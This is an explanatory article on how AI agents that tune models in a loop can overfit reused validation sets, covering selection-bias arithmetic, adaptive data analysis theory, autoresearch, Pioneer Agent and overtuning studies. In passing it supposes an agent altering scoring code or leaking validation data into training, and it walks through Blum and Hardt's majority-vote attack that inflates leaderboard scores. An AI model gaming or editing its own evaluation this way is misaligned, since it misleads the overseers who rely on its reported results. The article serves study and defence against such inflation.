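# Keeping validation sets fixed and out of training when an AI agent tunes a model against its own score

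## Training, validation and test data when an agent runs the loop

In machine learning, a validation set is a collection of examples that developers keep out of a model's training and use to compare versions of the model. For a long time, a person or a fairly simple search program ran those comparisons. Now an AI agent can collect data, train a model, score it on the validation set and use the result to choose what to try next, often overnight and without a person deciding each step. The agent uses the score to guide its search, and people later cite the same score as evidence that the agent succeeded. But a score that has guided a long search is weaker evidence of how the model will perform on new examples than the same score from a single measurement.

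### What each set of data may decide

Suppose a developer is building a spam filter for text messages and has 5,000 messages correctly labeled as spam or not spam. The developer shuffles them and splits them into groups of 4,000, 500 and 500.

The 4,000 messages are the training set. Fitting the model to them sets its parameters, the numbers that turn a message into a label. The filter's score on these messages is a poor guide to how well it works, because a more flexible model can nearly always match its training examples more closely. *Training, Testing, and Evaluating Different Models*, a set of University of Edinburgh course notes, gives the example of a fitted straight line, which never does worse on its training data than a constant, even when the data are random noise.

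The next 500 messages are the validation set, and no version of the filter trains on them. The developer trains, say, ten versions and keeps whichever labels the most of these 500 correctly. The validation set may therefore influence every choice between models, including how large the model is, how fast it learns, how to clean the text, which extra messages to collect, and when to stop. It should affect the parameters only through those choices.

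The last 500 messages are the sealed test set, and they must not influence any choice about the filter. The developer scores the chosen filter on them once, at the end, and reports the result. The aim is to estimate the generalization error, which is the average error on future messages. Because no choice about the filter depended on the sealed messages, the error on them is an unbiased estimate, meaning that it may be too high or too low but is right on average. This assumes that future messages come from the same source as the sample, which the Edinburgh notes call a big assumption and usually a wrong one. The winning validation score tends to overstate the filter's performance, because the best of ten versions is probably good but probably also a bit lucky, and the luck does not carry over to new messages. This overstatement is called selection bias.

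Whether a set is a test set depends on how people use it, not on what the file is called. Suppose the sealed score is disappointing, so the developer changes how the filter handles links and scores the new version on the same 500 messages. The developer has now used those messages to choose the filter, which makes them a second validation set. The University of Edinburgh notes describe this kind of reuse as a series of small re-runs, each harmless on its own, whose effects build up. They give the example of Greg Park, who entered a contest on Kaggle, a site that hosts prediction competitions. Park knew about overfitting, which means fitting quirks in particular data that do not recur in new data, but still tuned to the public leaderboard. Park reached second place on it, then dropped below one of the organizers' own baselines when Kaggle re-ranked the entries on a second test set. Google's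 *Datasets*, a unit of the company's introductory machine-learning course, says that validation and test sets "wear out" with repeated use and that the remedy is to collect fresh data.

### The tuning loop

With the spam filter as the example, one pass of a tuning loop goes like this:

1. The agent proposes a change, such as adding more training messages that contain links, or switching to a larger model.
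2. It trains a new filter on the training set.
3. The evaluation harness, meaning the code, metric and labels that turn the filter's outputs into a number, scores the filter on the 500 validation messages.
4. The agent keeps the change if the score improved and discards it otherwise.
5. It reads the score, and often the individual mistakes too, and uses them to decide what to try next.

The loop repeats until the score reaches a preset level, called the score gate, or until time or money runs out. The last step in the list creates most of the difficulty because scores from earlier rounds shape later proposals. The validation set therefore influences which models the agent builds as well as which one it selects. Adaptive reuse means scoring on the same examples again when earlier scores on them have shaped the models.

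*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) gives the loop a formal statement. An agent has a training set $D_{\text{train}}$ and a validation set $D_{\text{val}}$, both drawn independently from the same distribution. In each round $t = 1, \dots, T$ it changes the training script, trains a model $h_t$ on $D_{\text{train}}$ and asks for feedback on $h_t$ from $D_{\text{val}}$. After $T$ rounds it reports its best model $\hat{h}$ with its average loss on the validation set, $\hat{R}_{D_{\text{val}}}(\hat{h})$. The true risk $R(\hat{h})$ is the expected loss on a new example from the distribution. The quantity to worry about is

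$$R(\hat{h}) - \hat{R}_{D_{\text{val}}}(\hat{h}),$$

the amount by which the model does worse on fresh examples than its validation result suggests. This gap can in principle be large, even though no model in the loop ever trains on $D_{\text{val}}$. The feedback is enough to let the agent tune to those particular samples.

A person tuning the filter by hand runs the same loop as an AI agent, but gets through fewer rounds. A person might train a handful of filters in a day, while an agent with short training runs can train a hundred overnight, and each filter is another chance for a lucky score.

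A person who has checked the same 500 messages eighty times may also begin to distrust the result. Park's case shows that this is a weak safeguard, but an agent lacks even this unless someone builds it in. Over a long run, the agent's context (the text it can take into account at once) fills up, and the software around it compresses or drops the older steps. A log on disk can preserve every score, but it doesn't show how much less reliable the validation set has become through repeated use unless the loop also counts how often scores have guided a choice.

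An agent working through a command line often also has write access to the training data, the validation data and the scoring code. It can mix validation messages into the training set while merging two files, or change what the score measures while fixing an unrelated bug. A person can make the same mistakes, but an agent is more likely to make them when nobody is reviewing the changes.

### Autoresearch, the loop in three files

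The simplest well-known version is Andrej Karpathy's *autoresearch*, which he put online in March 2026. The agent's job is to improve the training of a small language model on a single graphics processor. The agent may edit anything in `train.py`, which contains the model and its training procedure, but it may not edit any other file. It must treat `prepare.py`, which holds the data preparation and scoring code, as read-only. A human writes and revises the agent's instructions in a third, plain-text file.

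Each experiment trains the model for five minutes, then measures validation bits per byte, the average number of bits the model needs to encode each byte of held-out text. A lower score is better. The agent keeps its edit if the score improves; otherwise, it reverts to the previous version and tries something else. The fixed training time makes experiments comparable whatever the agent changes, and it allows about 12 experiments an hour, or about 100 in a night.

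The important design choice is keeping the two code files separate, so that the agent can rewrite the model completely and still face the same test. In Karpathy's description, though, the agent is only instructed not to modify the scoring file, which is weaker protection than locking it. *Agentic Autoresearch for Cell-Edge Power Control* (2026), which adapts the design to setting transmission power in mobile networks, checks a cryptographic fingerprint of the scoring file at every iteration to detect any edits.

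Kahn (2026), in *‘The Karpathy Loop’*, reported that an agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements, and that the same 20 changes cut the training time of a somewhat larger model by 11%. Critics replied that automated searches over model designs had existed for years. Karpathy answered that those methods were far weaker than a language model that writes arbitrary code and learns from its earlier experiments. This is a fair description of the advance, but the agent learns from the validation score, so it is reusing the validation data adaptively.

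Early on, according to VentureBeat, a user called alexisthual asked in the project's discussion pages whether so many experiments would eventually "spoil" the validation set. Another asked whether a fall in the score from 0.9979 to 0.9697, about 3%, was noticeable in practice. The transfer to a larger model is somewhat reassuring, because changes that only suited one small model's validation score would be unlikely to speed up a different model. But it does not show how much of the small model's gain would hold on new text, and autoresearch, as Karpathy describes it, has one metric and no sealed test set that could measure this.

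Later projects that borrowed the design have dealt with this in different ways. *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026), which applies the loop to recordings of Quran recitation, notes that community reports on scaling up the loop name its central weakness as Goodhart risk, the tendency of a measure to lose its value once it becomes a target. *MAGNET* (2026) describes a system for building specialist models that uses one evaluation set to analyze errors, choose the model and decide when to stop. It warns that this risks overfitting and recommends keeping a separate test set for the final report or, where data are too scarce, acknowledging the limitation. The mobile-network study calls its loop score a selection set and reports figures from scoring the winner once on separately generated data.

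*SoL-Pi* (2026), whose loop searches for ways to make the software around an AI agent run more efficiently, has the strictest procedure. It reserves a whole benchmark for the end and opens it only once the candidate is frozen. If the candidate fails there, *SoL-Pi* rejects it and does not start another round of optimization, because doing so would turn the reserved benchmark into a validation set.

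### Pioneer Agent, where the agent also builds the validation set

In autoresearch, a person has already prepared the data and the scoring code. *Pioneer Agent* (Atreja, White and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from the company Fastino Labs that gives this work to the agent too. The system fine-tunes models, which means training an existing model further for one particular job. In cold-start mode, the agent, which runs on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, receives only a short request, such as to fine-tune a named model on a named benchmark. It has web search, tools for reading and editing files, and an unrestricted command line.

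The agent first identifies the type of task and finds suitable data, or generates some with a stronger model. Before any training, it builds a validation set with separate slices for inputs that should trigger a label, inputs that should not, and cases that are easily confused. This set stays fixed for the whole search, and none of it may enter the training data. To set up scoring, the agent installs standard packages for some benchmarks. For others, including a set of grade-school math problems, it writes code to extract and check the model's answers.

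After that the loop begins. In each iteration the agent trains at least two configurations in parallel and scores both on the full validation set. What it does next depends on the score:

- Below 0.80, it rebuilds the training data.
- Between 0.80 and 0.95, it leaves the data alone and tunes the training settings.
- Above 0.95, it adds two or three examples for each remaining pattern of failure.
- If the score has dropped since the previous iteration, it rolls back.

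The search ends when the score passes a gate, 0.96 by default, or when the agent has used 1,500 steps. The agent may lower the gate if it judges that training can't fix the remaining failures. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, it attributed 89% of the failures to facts missing from a 3-billion-parameter model, and stopped at a score of 48.6%.

Atreja and colleagues ran cold-start mode on eight tasks, each of which took 4 to 13 iterations. A small Llama model went from 5.3% to 72.6% on multiple-choice science questions, largely because it initially did not answer in the required format. Qwen3-8B, a stronger model, went from 91.7% to 93.3% on the same benchmark. On a spam-detection task, the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalizes both missed spam and false alarms, rose from 0.159 to 0.997, the only one of the paper's eight final scores above 0.96.

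All of these figures come from the held-out validation sets that the agent built before training. At every iteration, the agent used these same sets to decide whether to rework the data, what to tune, what to keep and when to stop. One of them is HumanEval, a public benchmark of 164 programming problems that other researchers use as a test. Here it served as a validation set, because its scores guided the search. The paper argues that a candidate's score reflects true task performance because every candidate is fully trained and fully scored. That is reasonable for one candidate scored once, but it is not true of the winner of a search, which was chosen for its score.

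This matters much more for some tasks than for others. Luck among a few dozen candidates cannot explain a rise of 67 points. It could much more easily explain the 1.6-point gain for Qwen3-8B, which came after 13 iterations on a task where the first training run had worsened the score by 3.9 points. Scoring each final model once on unused examples would have settled the question, and would have taken very little compute compared with the search.

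Pioneer Agent's rule against training on the validation set therefore addresses only half of the problem. Readers of any such score also need to know whether the held-out examples leaked, meaning that information about them reached the training data or the model. Google gives the example of a spam classifier that achieves 99% precision on both its training and its test data because copies of the same emails are in both sets. To find this kind of leakage, someone has to compare the two sets.

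How often the score has guided a choice also matters. Even if the 500 validation messages in the spam example were free of duplicates, correctly labeled and absent from every training run, the best of several hundred filters would still tend to score higher on them than on new messages. Detecting this requires a record of how many times the loop used the score, or a set of messages the loop has never used, because inspecting the validation data won't reveal it.

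## Why picking the best score makes the score too high

Selection bias arises because a validation set has a limited number of examples, so every score depends partly on which examples happen to be in the set. If the agent had chosen its list of models before seeing any scores, the best score would usually be too high by a few percentage points. If the agent uses each score to build the next model, the best score can in principle be too high by tens of points.

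### How noisy a single score is

Suppose a spam filter has a true accuracy of $p$, meaning that it would label a fraction $p$ of all future messages correctly. Its score on $n$ randomly drawn messages is the share it gets right. Each message is like the toss of a coin that lands heads with probability $p$, and the share of heads in $n$ tosses has a standard error of

$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

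The standard error is the typical distance between the score and the true accuracy. For a filter that is 80% accurate, it is 2.3 points with 300 validation messages, 1.8 points with 500, and 0.6 points with 5,000. The score is off by more than one standard error about a third of the time, and by more than two about one time in twenty. Halving the standard error takes four times as many messages.

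The formula assumes that the messages are independent. Five slightly different copies of one scam message carry little more information than a single copy, so a score from a validation set full of near-duplicates is noisier than a score from the same number of independent messages.

For one filter, the score is still an unbiased estimate. The trouble starts when the agent compares several.

### The best of many scores

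Suppose the agent trains $k$ filters that all have the same true accuracy, and that the luck of each is independent of the others'. It keeps the filter with the highest score. On average that score exceeds the true accuracy by about

$$\sigma \cdot m_k,$$

where $m_k$ is the expected value of the largest of $k$ draws from a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It is 1.54 for 10 draws, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000.

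With 100 filters and 300 messages, the overstatement is 2.3 × 2.51, or about 5.8 points. The agent would report 85.8% accuracy for a filter that gets 80% of new messages right. With 5,000 messages, the same search overstates accuracy by only 1.4 points. The table gives the overstatement, in percentage points, for filters with a true accuracy of 80%.

| Validation messages | Best of 10 | Best of 100 | Best of 1,000 |
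|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 3.6 | 5.8 | 7.5 |
| 500 | 2.8 | 4.5 | 5.8 |
| 1,000 | 1.9 | 3.2 | 4.1 |
| 5,000 | 0.9 | 1.4 | 1.8 |

Testing more candidates inflates the best score only slowly, because $m_k$ grows about as fast as the square root of the logarithm of $k$. With 300 messages, going from 100 filters to 1,000 adds 1.7 points to the inflation. Using more messages reduces the inflation much more than testing fewer filters does.

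A score gate has the same weakness. Suppose the loop stops as soon as a filter labels at least 96% of 500 messages correctly, and every filter the agent can build has a true accuracy of 94%. Each filter has about a 3% chance of passing. If the agent tries 30 of them, and their scores are again independent, the chance that at least one passes is about 60%.

### Similar candidates, and candidates that really are better

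These figures are too pessimistic for most loops, because an agent's candidates are usually variants of each other. Two filters that differ in one setting make mostly the same mistakes, so an unusually easy set of messages raises both scores. If every pair of scores has correlation $r$, each filter's luck splits into a part that all the filters share and a part of its own:

$$\sigma\left(\sqrt{r}\,Z_0 + \sqrt{1-r}\,Z_i\right),$$

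where $Z_0$ and the $Z_i$ are independent standard normal draws. Picking the highest score can only exploit the differences between filters, so the expected overstatement shrinks by a factor of $\sqrt{1-r}$. At $r = 0.8$ the 5.8 points become 2.6. For two filters that are each 80% accurate, a correlation of 0.8 means that one is right and the other wrong on only about 6% of messages, which is plausible for two versions of one model.

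The shared luck still pushes all the scores up or down together, so comparing the candidates won't reveal it.

The candidates may also differ in true accuracy, which is the reason for searching. Suppose their true accuracies follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\tau$. Then luck accounts, on average, for a fraction $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+\tau^2)$ of the winner's lead over the average candidate. If $\tau$ and $\sigma$ are both 2.3 points, the best of 100 scores will be about 8.2 points above the average. On average, half of that lead is luck, so the search finds a better filter, but the filter's score is about 4.1 points too high.

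Early in a search, when some changes make a large difference, $\tau$ is large and most of the lead is real. Later changes tend to matter less, so luck accounts for a growing share of each apparent improvement, and the small gains at the end of a long run are less reliable.

### When earlier scores shape later models

In the calculations so far, the agent could have trained all its models first and scored them afterwards. Statistics offers a guarantee for that case. As Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, a study of competition leaderboards, set out, if someone fixes $k$ models without looking at the validation set, the probability that any of their scores is off by more than $\varepsilon$ is at most

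$$2k\,e^{-2\varepsilon^2 n}.$$

For 100 filters and 500 messages, this gives at least a 95% probability that all 100 scores lie within 9.1 points of the filters' true accuracies. That margin is wide, but it holds for any 100 filters.

In a tuning loop the list of models is not fixed, because the second filter depends on the score of the first. A score on 500 messages can take 501 values, so the agent might build any of 501 different second filters. By the hundredth round, it could have arrived at any of up to $501^{99}$ filters. The guarantee has to cover all of them, including those the agent never built. Substituting that number for $k$ gives a margin of about 79 points, which is too wide to be useful.

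This counting only shows that one line of reasoning breaks down. To show that scores really can go badly wrong, Blum and Hardt describe an attack that needs no knowledge of the task. A slightly modified version, applied to spam, goes like this:

1. The agent writes a rule that labels messages arbitrarily. For example, the rule turns the text into a number by some meaningless arithmetic and answers "spam" if the number is even. It is right half the time.
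2. The agent scores the rule on the validation set. If the score is below 50%, the agent reverses all of the rule's answers.
3. It does the same with many other arbitrary rules, $k$ in all.
4. It combines them into one filter, which labels each message by majority vote.

(Blum and Hardt discard the rules that do worse than half. Reversing them instead puts every query to use.)

With 1,000 validation messages, the score of an arbitrary rule has a standard error of 1.6 points. After the reversals, the rules score 51.3% on average. An advantage of 1.3 points is tiny, but each rule now has a 51.3% chance of being right about any given validation message, and the rules err independently of each other. A majority of them is therefore right considerably more often than any one of them. The accuracy of the vote on the validation set is approximately

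$$\Phi\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{2k}{\pi n}}\right),$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal draw falls below $x$. With 1,000 messages this gives about 60% after 100 queries and 79% after 1,000. On new messages every rule is still a coin toss, whether or not the agent reversed it, so the true accuracy of the vote is 50%.

Keeping only the best of the arbitrary rules would have given a score of about 54% after 100 queries and 55% after 1,000. The vote scores so much higher because it combines the chance gains of all the rules. Its overstatement grows roughly with $\sqrt{k/n}$, while the best-of-$k$ overstatement grows with $\sqrt{\log k / n}$. With the vote, about 25 queries on 1,000 messages are enough to make the score 5 points too high.

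The agent never trained on a validation message, and each individual rule's score was within a few points of its true value. Only the combined filter's score was badly misleading, because only its design depended on earlier scores.

Blum and Hardt simulated their version of the attack on a leaderboard like Kaggle's, with 12,000 labels, 4,000 of which determined the public score. As submissions increased, the public score kept improving, while accuracy on the other 8,000 labels stayed near 50%. The attacker did not need to know which 4,000 labels counted.

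*Program Analysis for Adaptive Data Analysis* (2026) gives a matching upper limit on this error. If the answers are suitably rounded averages, the largest error over $k$ adaptive questions is, with high probability, at most of the order of $\sqrt{k/n}$.

### How many questions a validation set can answer

Theorists study a more general form of this problem called adaptive data analysis. An analyst asks for the population averages of functions with values between 0 and 1, and a mechanism estimates them from a sample of $n$ examples. For instance, a filter's accuracy is the average of a function that is 1 for a correctly labeled message and 0 otherwise. The analyst may use earlier answers to choose later questions, and every answer should be within $\alpha$ of the true average.

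*Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2014) gave the first methods that provably do better than reporting plain averages. *Algorithmic Stability for Adaptive Data Analysis* (Bassily, Nissim and colleagues, 2015) improved the bounds. The table leaves out constants and, for the noisy answers, logarithmic factors.

| Questions and answers | Examples needed for $k$ questions | Questions that $n$ examples support |
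|---|---|---|
| Fixed in advance, plain averages | $\log k/\alpha^2$ | exponentially many in $n$ |
| Adaptive, plain averages | $k/\alpha^2$ | about $\alpha^2 n$ |
| Adaptive, averages with added noise | $\sqrt{k}/\alpha^2$ | about $\alpha^4 n^2$ |

With a million examples and a tolerated error of one percentage point, $\alpha^2 n$ is 100 and $\alpha^4 n^2$ is 10,000. So, ignoring constant factors, adding noise squares the number of questions that can be answered within that error.

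The majority vote works because each score reveals a little about the particular labels in the validation set. Adding the right amount of random noise makes the answers less exact but safer, because they then depend very little on any single example. This property is called differential privacy. An agent that can learn almost nothing about individual examples can't fit a model to them, though it can still learn about the population.

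Dwork and colleagues also found a method that answers exponentially many adaptive questions, but it is of little practical use because its running time grows with the number of possible examples, which is astronomical for text messages. In *Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard*, Hardt and Ullman (2014) proved that no efficient method can stay accurate for much more than $n^3$ adaptive questions. In *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery*, Steinke and Ullman (2014) lowered the limit to about $n^2$, which is roughly what added noise achieves. Both results assume that one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse, exist. Much of cryptography depends on the same assumption.

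In both proofs, the analyst uses fingerprinting codes to work out which examples are in the sample. Cryptographers invented these codes to trace pirated films and software to the buyers who leaked them. In Hardt and Ullman's proof, each round of about $n^2$ questions exposes one more example. Once the analyst knows nearly the whole sample, it can ask a question for which the sample is unrepresentative. The proofs need data with many dimensions, because a large sample from a small set of possible examples resembles the population whatever the analyst asks.

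The randomness is essential against an analyst with unlimited computing power. Cohen, Kaplan and colleagues (2026) proved in *Is Randomness Necessary for Adaptive Data Analysis?* that such an analyst can force any deterministic mechanism to fail after roughly $n$ questions, so a fixed scheme for rounding the answers can't handle far more of the analyst's questions than plain averages can.

None of these formulas gives a developer a usable query budget, because they describe how the limits grow and their constants are large. The obvious alternative to adding noise is to split the validation set into $k$ pieces and use a fresh piece for each question. According to *Guaranteed Validity for Empirical Approaches to Adaptive Data Analysis* (2019), even optimized worst-case bounds for noisy answers need extremely large samples before they improve on splitting. Splitting also needs a lot of data.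 *Information, Privacy and Stability in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2017) puts its expected error at the order of $\sqrt{k \log k / n}$, slightly worse than the $\sqrt{k/n}$ error of plain averages against a hostile analyst.

### Would a real agent do this?

The majority vote example proves that a score can be almost meaningless even though no validation example entered training, but not how often that happens. Real agents don't submit arbitrary rules. They try changes that might work, such as a different learning rate or more training data, and most of their candidates resemble each other, which is a good reason not to read the theory as a forecast.

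*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* addresses the same puzzle. Researchers have found much less overfitting on heavily reused benchmarks than worst-case theory predicts, and the paper's explanation is that successful strategies have short descriptions. If the agent's final choice amounts to 20 yes-or-no decisions about standard techniques, the search could have ended in only about a million different models, far fewer than $501^{99}$. The guarantee for a fixed list then applies with a million in place of $k$, and on 5,000 examples it gives a margin of about 4 points.

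Another objection to the $n^2$ limit is that its proofs give the analyst, but not the mechanism, knowledge of the population from the start. *Adaptive Data Analysis in a Balanced Adversarial Model* (2023) calls this assumption too strong for most applications, since a researcher testing hypotheses usually has no such advantage. That seems right, but plain averages are still vulnerable to the majority-vote attack, in which the agent knows nothing about spam. Nearly every tuning loop reports plain averages.

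More natural strategies can also go wrong. Dwork and colleagues describe an analyst who has $n$ samples with $d$ measured attributes and wants a linear model, a weighted sum of the attributes, whose average value is as high as possible. The analyst checks whether each attribute is positive or negative on average, then gives it a weight with that sign. When the data are pure noise, every such model has a true value of 0, but the analyst's model has an expected value on the sample of

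$$\sqrt{\frac{2d}{\pi n}}.$$

This is the same expression as for the majority vote, with attributes in place of arbitrary rules. With 100 attributes and 1,000 samples, it equals 0.25. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) reports a related simulation in which an analyst builds a classifier using a common strategy that includes variable selection, and overfits an ordinary held-out set.

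The keep-or-discard rule of a tuning loop can accumulate lucky gains. Suppose a filter is no better than a coin toss on 80 of the 500 validation messages. The agent tries 20 edits, each of which changes the filter's answers on a different four of these 80. None of the edits improves the filter on new messages, but the agent keeps any edit that happens to correct more validation answers than it spoils. The average gain is 0.75 messages per edit, counting discarded edits as zero, so after 20 edits the score has risen by about 15 messages, or 3 points. If the agent had tried each edit separately on the original filter and kept only the best, it could have gained at most four messages, or 0.8 points.

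This example is simpler than an actual run, in which edits overlap and some of them help. But it only requires a loop that builds each version on the last successful one, as Karpathy's autoresearch does.

A reused test set is also harder to overfit when there are more possible labels, as *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) found in theory and in experiments. With more labels, an agent that doesn't know the right one is more likely to guess wrong. Spam detection has only two labels, which makes it the worst case for reuse.

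### When the search ends with a worse model

If every candidate's score is inflated by the same amount, the search still picks the best model, and only the reported score is wrong. But noise can also change the order of the candidates, and then the search may discard a good model for a worse one.

Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, showed this happening with ordinary tuning. They generated 1,000 small datasets of 64 examples from a known distribution, so they could compute each model's true error. On each dataset, they tuned a classifier's settings step by step to lower its cross-validation error. Cross-validation means splitting the data into parts, holding out each part in turn while training on the rest, and averaging the results. The cross-validation error fell throughout the search, but the true error,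 on average, fell only for the first 30 to 40 steps and then slowly rose as the search began to fit the peculiarities of each sample.

The cause was the variance of the score, or how much it changes from one sample to another. A score that is right on average can still be a poor guide, because the agent has only one validation set and will find whichever settings look best on it. Cawley and Talbot tuned a classifier on 100 different validation sets of 64 examples each, always with the same training data. The models ranged from far too simple to far too complicated. With validation sets of 256 examples, the chosen settings clustered much more closely around the best ones.

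They also compared two versions of a classifier on 13 standard datasets, one with a single scale setting for all the input features and one with a separate setting for each feature. The flexible version can imitate the simple one exactly, so with perfect tuning it could never do worse, but its test error was significantly higher on most of the datasets and significantly lower on only one. On a heart-disease dataset with 13 features, the flexible version had a lower total squared error on the measure used for tuning (37.0 against 42.6) but a higher error rate on test data (22.8% against 16.7%). The extra settings had mainly given the search more ways to fit noise. An agent that can rewrite the whole training program has far more freedom than this search had.

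Researchers sometimes tune a model once on all their data and then estimate its error by cross-validation on the same data. Cawley and Talbot compared this shortcut with the correct procedure, which repeats the tuning inside each split without the held-out part. The shortcut gave a lower error estimate on all 13 datasets, even though there were only two settings to tune. The difference was 1.2 points on a breast-cancer dataset and mostly below a third of a point elsewhere. In many cases, this difference was about as large as the typical difference between competing learning methods, so it could easily make the wrong method look best.

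Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, measured how often tuning ends with a worse model than it had already found. Hyperparameters are settings chosen before training, such as the learning rate. The current leader at any point in a search is the configuration with the best validation score so far. Schneider and colleagues define overtuning as the current leader's true error minus the lowest true error of any leader up to that point. They distinguish it from meta-overfitting, or the validation-test gap, which is the difference between the leader's true error and its validation error.

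To compare overtuning across tasks, Schneider and colleagues divide it by the largest true improvement over the starting configuration by any leader. Suppose a filter starts with a true error of 10%, a later leader reaches 6%, and the search ends at 7%. The overtuning is 1 point, and the relative overtuning is 1 divided by the 4-point improvement, or 0.25. If the search ended at 11%, the relative overtuning would be 1.25. A value above 1 means the final model is worse than the starting one, which they call severe.

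A reanalysis of the records of seven large studies of hyperparameter tuning used separate test data to estimate the true errors. About 60% of the runs showed no overtuning, and 70% had a relative value below 0.1. About 10% were severe. These percentages cover only runs in which some leader improved on the starting configuration by more than 0.001. The other 38.5% or so of runs were left out because the ratio is unstable when the improvement is that small. Results varied widely between studies. One had almost no overtuning, while in two others more than half of the runs had some and more than 15% were severe.

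Schneider and colleagues looked more closely at 14,400 runs from one of the studies with frequent overtuning. Each run tried 500 randomly chosen configurations. Overtuning became more likely as the search went on, though the effect leveled off. The odds of overtuning with datasets of 5,000 examples were a little over half the odds with datasets of 500. Repeated cross-validation lowered the odds by nearly 40% compared with a single held-out set. The more flexible learning methods were much more prone to overtuning than a simple linear one.

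The same data provide a limited test of whether adaptive reuse makes the problem worse in ordinary tuning. Schneider and colleagues compared random search, which ignores earlier scores, with two programs that use those scores to choose the next configuration. The adaptive programs had slightly higher odds of any overtuning, but when it occurred it was about a quarter smaller. One of them also found configurations that did slightly better on test data than those from random search. Using earlier scores apparently helped the search more than it hurt. But these programs could only choose values for a short list of settings. An agent that can write any code and choose its own training data has much more room to fit the validation set.

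## How much overfitting has been measured

For about a decade before AI agents began tuning models, image-recognition researchers ran a slower version of the same loop. They trained models, scored them on the same few public test sets, read each other's results and built on whatever had scored best. In theory, this adaptive reuse could have made the scores nearly meaningless. Several teams have checked whether it did, first for human researchers and more recently for agents, and their results are mixed.

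### New test sets for old benchmarks

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built new test sets for two heavily used benchmarks, CIFAR-10 (tiny pictures in ten classes) and ImageNet (larger photographs in 1,000 classes). They collected 2,000 new images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet, using each benchmark's original image source and labeling instructions. Then they scored existing models on the new images.

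Every model did worse, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and about 11 to 14 on ImageNet. The top ImageNet model fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. This looks like overfitting, but the new images might also just be harder. Recht and colleagues split the change in a model's error rate into three parts:

$$L_S - L_{S'} = (L_S - L_D) + (L_D - L_{D'}) + (L_{D'} - L_{S'}).$$

Here $L_S$ and $L_{S'}$ are the error rates on the old and new test images, while $L_D$ and $L_{D'}$ are the error rates on all the images that the old and new collection processes could have produced. The first part, the adaptivity gap, is the bias from reusing the test set. The second, the distribution gap, is the difference in difficulty between the images the two processes produce. The third is random sampling error, which is unlikely to exceed one percentage point with 10,000 images.

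Telling the first two parts apart requires comparing many models. The later ones came out of more rounds of tuning on the same test images, so if reuse had caused the drop, these higher-scoring models should have lost the most accuracy, but they lost less than the earlier ones. Each extra point of accuracy on the old test set went with about 1.7 extra points on the new one for CIFAR-10, and 1.1 for ImageNet. AlexNet, an early neural network, lost 12.5 points on ImageNet, against 10.7 for the top model. Recht and colleagues could also recover the original ImageNet accuracies almost exactly by using only the easiest of their candidate images, which again suggests that harder images caused the drop.

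This is strong evidence against a large adaptivity gap. It is weaker evidence against a small one, because harder images can spread models' scores further apart, which could hide a gap of about a point that grew over the years.

The ranking of the models barely changed either, but most of them were far apart, with original ImageNet accuracies from 21% to 83%. At the top, where the models were originally within half a point of each other, the leader fell to third and the fourth-place model rose to first, although both scored 72.2% on the new images. Late in a tuning run, an agent has to choose between candidates about that close.

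Measuring overfitting in Kaggle competitions doesn't require collecting new images, because the organizers hold back a second test set from the start and use it only once, for the final ranking. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs et al., 2019) compared the public and final rankings of more than a hundred competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting across many kinds of data and models. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025), a position paper in favor of using competitions to evaluate AI, calls this result a deep surprise, given that thousands of teams may tune to the same public leaderboard.

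*Kaggle Chronicles* (2025), a review of the site's first 15 years, likewise found that public and private scores generally rise and fall together over a competition, though with considerable variance. Greg Park's fall from second place is consistent with this, since a leaderboard can be a good guide to the entrants as a whole and still mislead the one who tuned to it most.

### Why reuse did so little damage

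Part of the explanation is that the models resemble each other. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) measured how often two of 66 ImageNet models were both right or both wrong about an image. This happened on 85% of images, compared with the 62% expected if the models erred independently. All 66 models were right about the same 27.8% of images and wrong about the same 4.7%.

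For models of average accuracy, 85% agreement corresponds to a correlation of about 0.6 between their scores. By the formula for similar candidates in the previous section, this correlation reduces the part of the best score that is due to luck by a little over a third.

Mania and colleagues also calculated how many models researchers could score on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images and still be 95% sure that every score was within one percentage point of the model's true accuracy. The ordinary guarantee allows about 257,000 models. Accounting for how similar the models are allows roughly four times as many. A stronger assumption, that some images are easy for every model and that the models err independently on the rest, allows about 100 million. These figures show how much reuse a test set of that size can take when nobody chooses models by looking at earlier scores, but they don't settle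 the adaptive case, in which someone does.

Automated search produces similar models too. Mania and colleagues ran DARTS, a program that searches for good network designs, on CIFAR-10 and picked 20 of its candidates at random, which had an average accuracy of 96.8%. If their errors were independent, two such models would agree on about 93.8% of images, but they agreed on 97.5%, which again gives a correlation of about 0.6. An agent that changes one setting at a time gets the same protection against overfitting, though one that jumps between quite different kinds of model probably gets less.

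### When the agent sees only a score

Agents allow a new kind of experiment because researchers can start a fresh copy with no memory of earlier runs. Bertran, Roth and Wu used such copies in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* to test their explanation that successful strategies have short descriptions.

The researchers chose eight datasets. Five were for classification: predicting income from census data, classifying synthetic gene-expression data, judging whether a sentence is positive or negative, and recognizing images in CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The other three were for generating images, modeling language, and predicting which of two chatbot answers people prefer. The validation sets had 5,000 to 50,000 examples, except the one for language modeling, which had 5 million tokens (words or parts of words). For each dataset, they also set aside an equally large sealed test set,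 which they used for scoring only after the run.

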